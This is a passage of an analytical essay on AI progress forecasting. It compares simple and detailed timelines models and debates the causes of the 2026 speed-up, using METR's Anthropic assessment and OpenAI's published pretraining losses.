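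| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. For instance, if horizon growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late, while one due in 2032 arrives four years late.

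The formula works only if ε stays constant as compute grows. To check this, the team looked at models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and estimated most of their time horizons from other benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for models that had too much or too little training text for their size.

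The slope flattened slightly for the largest models. When the team allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from 2 years to 7. Such a large change from a slight flattening suggests that the delays in the table are illustrations more than predictions.

Comparing models that share the same algorithms also can't show where better algorithms come from. The data would look the same if labs needed no research compute to discover better algorithms. The assumption that only research compute matters is therefore the least tested part of the model. Whitfill and his coauthors tried adding human researchers as a second input, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

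A forecaster can use this model to compare paths for total compute, such as those caused by a chip shortage or a fall in investment. It is less suitable for a cap that applies only to training runs, since labs would respond by changing the proportions that the model keeps constant. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute.

The model has failed if horizon growth changes a lot while compute growth does not. This may already have happened. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, in 2024 and 2025 as before, while compute costs grew no faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour has since roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute shortage, although he thinks one could still limit progress later. Tadepalli's account of Anthropic,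 in which growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration, would fit the model better.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Another way to simplify is to remove parts from a detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes one of the most detailed models, which has 33 parameters. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when AI will far surpass the best humans at nearly all mental work. Thomas Kwa published an eight-parameter version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

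Kwa was mainly worried about how much the larger model depended on time horizon. One of that model's parameters sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, so he removed time horizon and assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026.

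Kwa also dropped "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, as a separate ability. In his version, AI gets ever closer to automating all of AI research but never does. Automated work cannot substitute for the tasks that remain, so human researchers limit the pace. He chose most of these changes to make the forecast more cautious. One change makes it less cautious, because his formula lets extra compute make up for scarce labour more easily than the larger model does.

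The remaining model has two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\bigl(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E_{50}]\bigr)$$

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human research labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The first equation is like the one in the compute-slowdown model, but with labour added. Because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

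The second equation gives the share of tasks AI can automate. *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve. The parameter *v* sets how quickly automation increases as models improve. Kwa guessed that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. For AI to go from automating 50% of tasks to 99%, effective compute would have to rise about 1,000-fold at the low end of that range and about 240-million-fold at the high end. At the growth rate Kwa assumed for the start of 2026, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

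He ran the model many times with values drawn from his ranges. The median date for 99% automation was 2032, and most runs produced between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The date depended mainly on *v* and on β, which sets how fast improvements get harder to find. Kwa concluded that the larger model's forecasts hold up fairly well without most of its details.

Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which guesses matter, but the model still relies on them. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and describes its values as "basically educated guesses". He wanted to test it against the years before 2026, but AI was doing too little research then for the test to be useful.

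Newer evidence partly tests Kwa's model. He assumed that AI was making researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive in January 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, he argued in July that individual researchers at Anthropic were already more than 2 times as productive, based on how much code they were producing. This fits the model, which allows a gain of about 3.6 times by then with the fastest values in his ranges, and about 7 times by early November. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain. If those reports are accurate and other labs have similar gains, automation is moving faster than even the fastest values in Kwa's ranges allow. The reports could also be exaggerated, or Anthropic could be well ahead of other labs.

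Forecasters can use Kwa's model to estimate the effects of slower compute growth or slower hiring, because it includes both. It was not built to forecast what happens after AI surpasses human researchers, since it leaves out the possibility that AI would then choose experiments much better than people do. It also leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy, such as more revenue to spend on chips.

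### How many causes to include

One reason to use few parameters is that there is little data. METR's original trend used 17 leading models, and its revision re-estimated only 11 of them. That is enough to estimate a slope, but not the separate effects of five drivers that rose together. A statistical model with many parameters could fit all 17 points almost perfectly by matching their random errors, and would then predict the next AI model badly. Each cause included also needs its own forecast, while a trend over time needs only the date, which is known in advance. Whitfill and his coauthors, for example, had to rely on OpenAI's spending plans, which the company may not carry out.

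A simple trend may also continue after one of its causes ends. Kwa points out that labs have moved from larger pretraining runs to training on human ratings, then to reinforcement learning for long tasks and to using more computing power when models answer questions. If labs keep finding new things to scale up, progress could stay on trend even if its cause changes every few years. Economists would call this a regularity in how labs respond to incentives, and it should last as long as labs have the money and opportunities to keep scaling.

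The case for modeling causes separately is strongest when someone expects one of them to change. A government considering a cap on compute can't predict the cap's effect from a trend that doesn't include compute. An investor who expects spending on chips to stop growing in 2030 has the same problem. Both need an estimate of compute's effect on progress, and even a rough one is better than the trend's implicit assumption that compute will keep growing as it has.

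Labour's share of the inputs to research matters for some forecasts but hardly for others. Kwa puts it at 12% to 35%, with compute making up the rest, while the compute-slowdown paper uses an existing estimate of 67% for OpenAI. In Kwa's model, the share makes little difference to the date of 99% automation, because labour and compute are both growing fast. It matters more for predicting the effect of a compute slowdown. Suppose AI help makes effective research labour grow tenfold a year while compute grows 3.5-fold, and compute growth then halves. By the compute-slowdown paper's formula, horizon growth falls by about 40% if labour's share is 25%, but by only 26% if it is 67%. This calculation makes a causal assumption, that AI labour would keep growing at the same pace with fewer new chips to run it on.

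## Explaining the speed-up of 2026

The balance between labour and compute in research is also central to a dispute about why Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than before. Another dispute is about why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February. In both cases, several possible causes occurred within months of each other, and the companies have published only part of the data that could distinguish between those causes.

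### What METR measured at Anthropic

The main evidence on Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free access to its models.

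The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

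The same scores also fit other patterns. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, with no other change in pace. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, which don't fit that pattern. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the points and finds that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. The faster trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. A forecaster would therefore expect a gain over the next year of roughly 15 points if the speed-up was a single jump, 25 if it was a jump with a steeper slope, and 29 if it was a lasting change of pace.

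METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively estimates that AI help causes about 80% of the *current* acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI may therefore have caused much less than 80% of the extra progress over the whole year. If its share rose steadily from 20% to 80%, for example, the average would be 50%. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, which also suggests a late rise in AI's contribution.

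Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Davidson notes that they also cover the details of the other factors in late 2025 and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Publishing everything might not end the dispute. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

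### A threshold that depends on the cause

Anthropic has a practical reason to care about attribution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

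Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

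Better statistics on AECI alone can't settle this. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above 2, and even an exact figure wouldn't show whether the second condition is met.

### Reinforcement learning as a late arrival

The pace of AI progress had already nearly doubled once, around April 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. Reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and greater use of compute for answering questions arrived too close together for a regression to separate their effects. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months after the estimated date, but Epoch AI based that date on so few models that it could easily be several months off.

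Looking at one lab at a time makes the record more informative. In comments on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models started improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about twofold, at a different time, so the industry's best models did not speed up twice, to four times the original pace. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up should not be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI.

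Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Anything both labs had in 2024, such as better chips or published research, should have sped up Anthropic as well, so the cause was probably something only OpenAI had. The comparison still can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because OpenAI introduced them together. For late 2025, the same logic is evidence against AI help as the main cause, since OpenAI's researchers also had coding agents but its models did not start improving faster again. This argument would be weaker if Anthropic's agents were better at research, or if its staff relied on them more.

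The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the break. It scored 10 points higher on the company's index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their pretraining losses were nearly the same. Training after pretraining was therefore already producing large gains, but the two models came out eight months apart, which works out to 15 points a year, the same pace as before the break. nostalgebraist's explanation requires Anthropic to have got much more from reinforcement learning in late 2025 than it did before.

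METR's finding about training compute makes a sudden expansion of reinforcement learning less likely, because the team saw compute figures for both reinforcement learning and pretraining. Better practice tasks could still have increased the gains without more compute. METR believes other factors mattered in late 2025, which is consistent with this, so nostalgebraist may well be right about the start of the speed-up but wrong about its continuation.

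Similar doubts arose earlier in the year, when only Mythos stood out. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's index had risen by about six months' worth of progress in two months with Mythos. He calculated that if AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, as one estimate suggested, progress would speed up only about 1.2-fold. He thought it more likely that Mythos was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up, or that it had done an unusually large training run. Later models have also scored above the old trend, so a fluke is now hard to believe. METR's finding, and Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, make training compute a weaker explanation for the year as a whole, though Mythos could still have been an exception.

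The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning arrived late, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly where it is, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI help is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless improvements become harder to find at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of labs' compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

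### AI help that leads to more research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab can also speed up by running more experiments. Tadepalli argues that AI help would have given Anthropic a strong reason to do so. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt's post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

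Suppose AI help makes research labour *K* times as productive. Researchers then have more ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more. If additional compute costs the same as before, the most profitable response is to multiply research compute by *K* as well. Software progress then speeds up by

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this and research compute 45%. Tadepalli applies the same split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. AI's direct share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and the extra research compute accounts for 36%. The other 20% still comes from causes unrelated to AI.

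Research compute is a mediator here. The *total effect* of AI help includes the progress that comes through research compute, and the *direct effect* excludes that progress. The table shows the difference when *K* is 2 and there are no other causes. "Old trend" means that research compute grows as it would have without AI help.

| AI help | Research compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
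| No | Old trend | 1 |
| Yes | Old trend | 1.46 |
| No | Twice the old trend | 1.37 |
| Yes | Twice the old trend | 2 |

To estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, one would compare the bottom row with the top one. On that comparison, AI accounts for the whole speed-up. A government considering a limit on research compute would instead compare the bottom row with the second. Holding research compute to the old trend would have prevented a little over half of the speed-up, even with AI help unrestricted. Tadepalli therefore thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict research compute.

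METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can therefore both be right if METR's figure is a total effect. If METR already excluded progress that came through extra research compute, multiplying by 0.55 removes that progress a second time. Outsiders can't check whether METR excluded it, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasoning.

Anthropic's threshold has the same ambiguity. The second condition, as Cotra summarises it, separates AI automation from growth in compute, but research compute may have grown because of AI help. AI's total effect accounts for most of the acceleration and its direct effect for less than half, so the company could reach opposite conclusions from the same data without miscalculating either.

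To get 44%, Tadepalli also assumes that research compute rose as much as labour productivity. The next table again divides METR's 80%, but without requiring the two to rise equally. "Half as much" is measured on a logarithmic scale, so it means that research compute doubles when labour becomes four times as productive.

| Increase in research compute | AI's direct share | Share through research compute |
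|---|---|---|
| As much as labour productivity | 44% | 36% |
| Half as much | 57% | 23% |
| 30% as much | 64% | 16% |
| None | 80% | 0% |

AI's direct share falls below 50% only if the increase in research compute is at least 73% as large as the increase in labour productivity. A shortage of chips could easily have kept the increase in compute below that level. If the cost of additional compute doubled with each doubling of research compute, the most profitable increase would be only about 35% as large as the increase in labour productivity, and AI's direct share would be 62%. Chips did become scarcer. Todd reported that the price of compute, which usually falls about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months.

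Anthropic's total spending on compute doesn't show whether its research compute grew faster than before. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that total spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the old trend already included steady growth. If research compute normally grew fourfold a year, it would have had to grow eightfold to end the year at twice the level expected from that trend. Anthropic could have done this by moving chips from other uses to experiments, which would not show up in total spending.

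### How much faster researchers would have to work

The role of research compute also affects estimates of how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra starts from the finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software must account for all of the acceleration. If software normally provides 55% of the growth in effective compute, it must improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

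She then assumes that labour and research compute are equally important, with exponents of 0.5, and that research compute has not sped up. The required increase in labour productivity is the square of the increase in software progress, or 4-fold to 9-fold. The required increase is much lower if research compute has risen to match.

| Increase in the pace of software progress | Labour productivity needed, Cotra's assumptions | With Tadepalli's exponents and research compute on its old trend | With research compute rising equally |
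|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| 3× | 9× | 7.4× | 3× |

Cotra raises her estimate to about 10-fold because faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so labour productivity must keep rising to maintain the new pace. She means that each researcher would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which is a much stronger claim than saying that each would have ten assistants. Greenblatt similarly defines a 4-fold gain as one where Anthropic would be as happy with its AI as with no AI and employees who worked four times as fast. Staff reported a 4-fold gain from Mythos, but he thought a gain that large very unlikely.

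Cotra finds support in the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff now report informally. But a gain that large fits poorly with Tadepalli's account. If labour had become ten times as productive and research compute had risen to match, software would be improving about ten times as fast, but METR's results imply only two or three times. Improvements would have to be much harder to find than before to explain the difference. Either the staff reports are too high or research compute rose much less than labour productivity.

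The cause of the speed-up matters less for predicting an intelligence explosion than one might expect. Davidson reasons that if AI help caused it, each gain in capability is producing more research labour than he had thought. If AI help did not cause it, and no other input grew faster, then the same research effort must be producing more progress. Either would make a self-sustaining loop more likely. His argument does not apply if the speed-up came from faster growth in hiring or research compute, which could not continue on a fixed stock of chips. On this point, Tadepalli's account is a bigger challenge to Davidson than nostalgebraist's is. But Davidson's reasoning is also less convincing if Anthropic adopted one powerful method late, because a single catch-up is weak evidence of how easy the next improvement will be.

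The most useful missing data is a monthly record of Anthropic's compute since 2024, with research, reinforcement learning, pretraining and customer use listed separately. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute, but a snapshot isn't enough to tell whether research compute rose above its trend. Monthly figures for reinforcement learning would also let forecasters test nostalgebraist's account, which predicts large gains from reinforcement learning just before October 2025.

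To measure the direct effect of AI help, Anthropic could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with an older one for some weeks, and keep every team's compute the same. A 2-fold to 3-fold gain over working without AI would mean that other inputs must have risen too, while a 4-fold to 9-fold gain would be enough to explain the speed-up by itself. The experiment would not measure the total effect, which also depends on how the company changes its compute budget.

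### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's case is about a different outcome, pretraining loss. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes pretraining loss as a measure that AI developers could share when they set safety standards. He released the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

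The ratio is so large mainly because the loss changed little for most of the earlier period. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop of 0.08 is larger than the fitted line's total fall of about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The record looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than a slow trend that became fast.

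A rough conversion of loss into compute suggests the same. Qiu and colleagues noted that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that rate, OpenAI's loss has recently fallen as if effective compute were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold a year during the earlier period. Estimates of effective compute growth for the whole field, which combine growth in training compute with software progress, range from about 16-fold to 52-fold a year. By this measure, 2026 was fairly normal and the plateau needs explaining. The conversion comes from much smaller models and different text, so it could be far off.

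The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for the plateau in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a new model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used compute it had previously been unable to use. There was also time for another large run, because GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four.

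gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. It is a strong candidate, because it uses facts that were public before OpenAI released the loss data and it explains both the plateau and the date of the change. It does not rule out AI help, which may have shortened the work of fixing pretraining or finding new methods. But the bend in the curve isn't evidence for AI help if OpenAI would have seen one anyway.

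Future losses could help test gw's account. OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year on average. If 2026 was a year of catching up, progress should eventually return to roughly that average. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take about a year and a half, compared with about five months at the 2026 pace. A quick fall to 0.70 would be evidence against a return to the old average, but it could result from more spending on training as easily as from AI help.

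### Checking the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more information, so the loss per token rises by about 5% even though the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide about 0.045 of real improvement, so the earlier decline would be about 0.115 instead of 0.07, and the later pace would be roughly four times the earlier one instead of seven.

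That error could not have produced the steep fall after February 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. A small sample is not enough to produce it either, because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all. A bias that favours newer models is more worrying. For example, if recent models wrote part of the code in the sample, later models trained on similar AI-written code would predict it better.

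OpenAI could check whether the bend is an artefact by testing the same 13 models on several larger collections of text, including some written before 2022, and reporting the loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the bend appeared in every collection, it would be real.

Even a real bend need not mean that finished models are improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of 5 December, suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill. Before 2026, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly by learning to reason at greater length, with almost no change in loss. If the gains then came more from pretraining and less from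 longer reasoning, the loss would fall much faster while overall capability stayed on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time. Kaplan, who published it, considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the two companies' loss levels can't be compared directly, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text.

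An analyst would need the training compute of each of the 13 models to separate the causes at OpenAI. If compute jumped in early 2026 and the losses followed the existing scaling law, unused compute would explain the bend. If the loss at a given amount of compute also fell suddenly, better software must have contributed, and the analyst would then need to find out when researchers developed the new methods. If most of the methods dated from 2024 and 2025 and OpenAI first applied them at full scale in 2026, that would support gw. If most dated from 2026 and came from experiments that AI agents had designed and run, AI help would be the better explanation.
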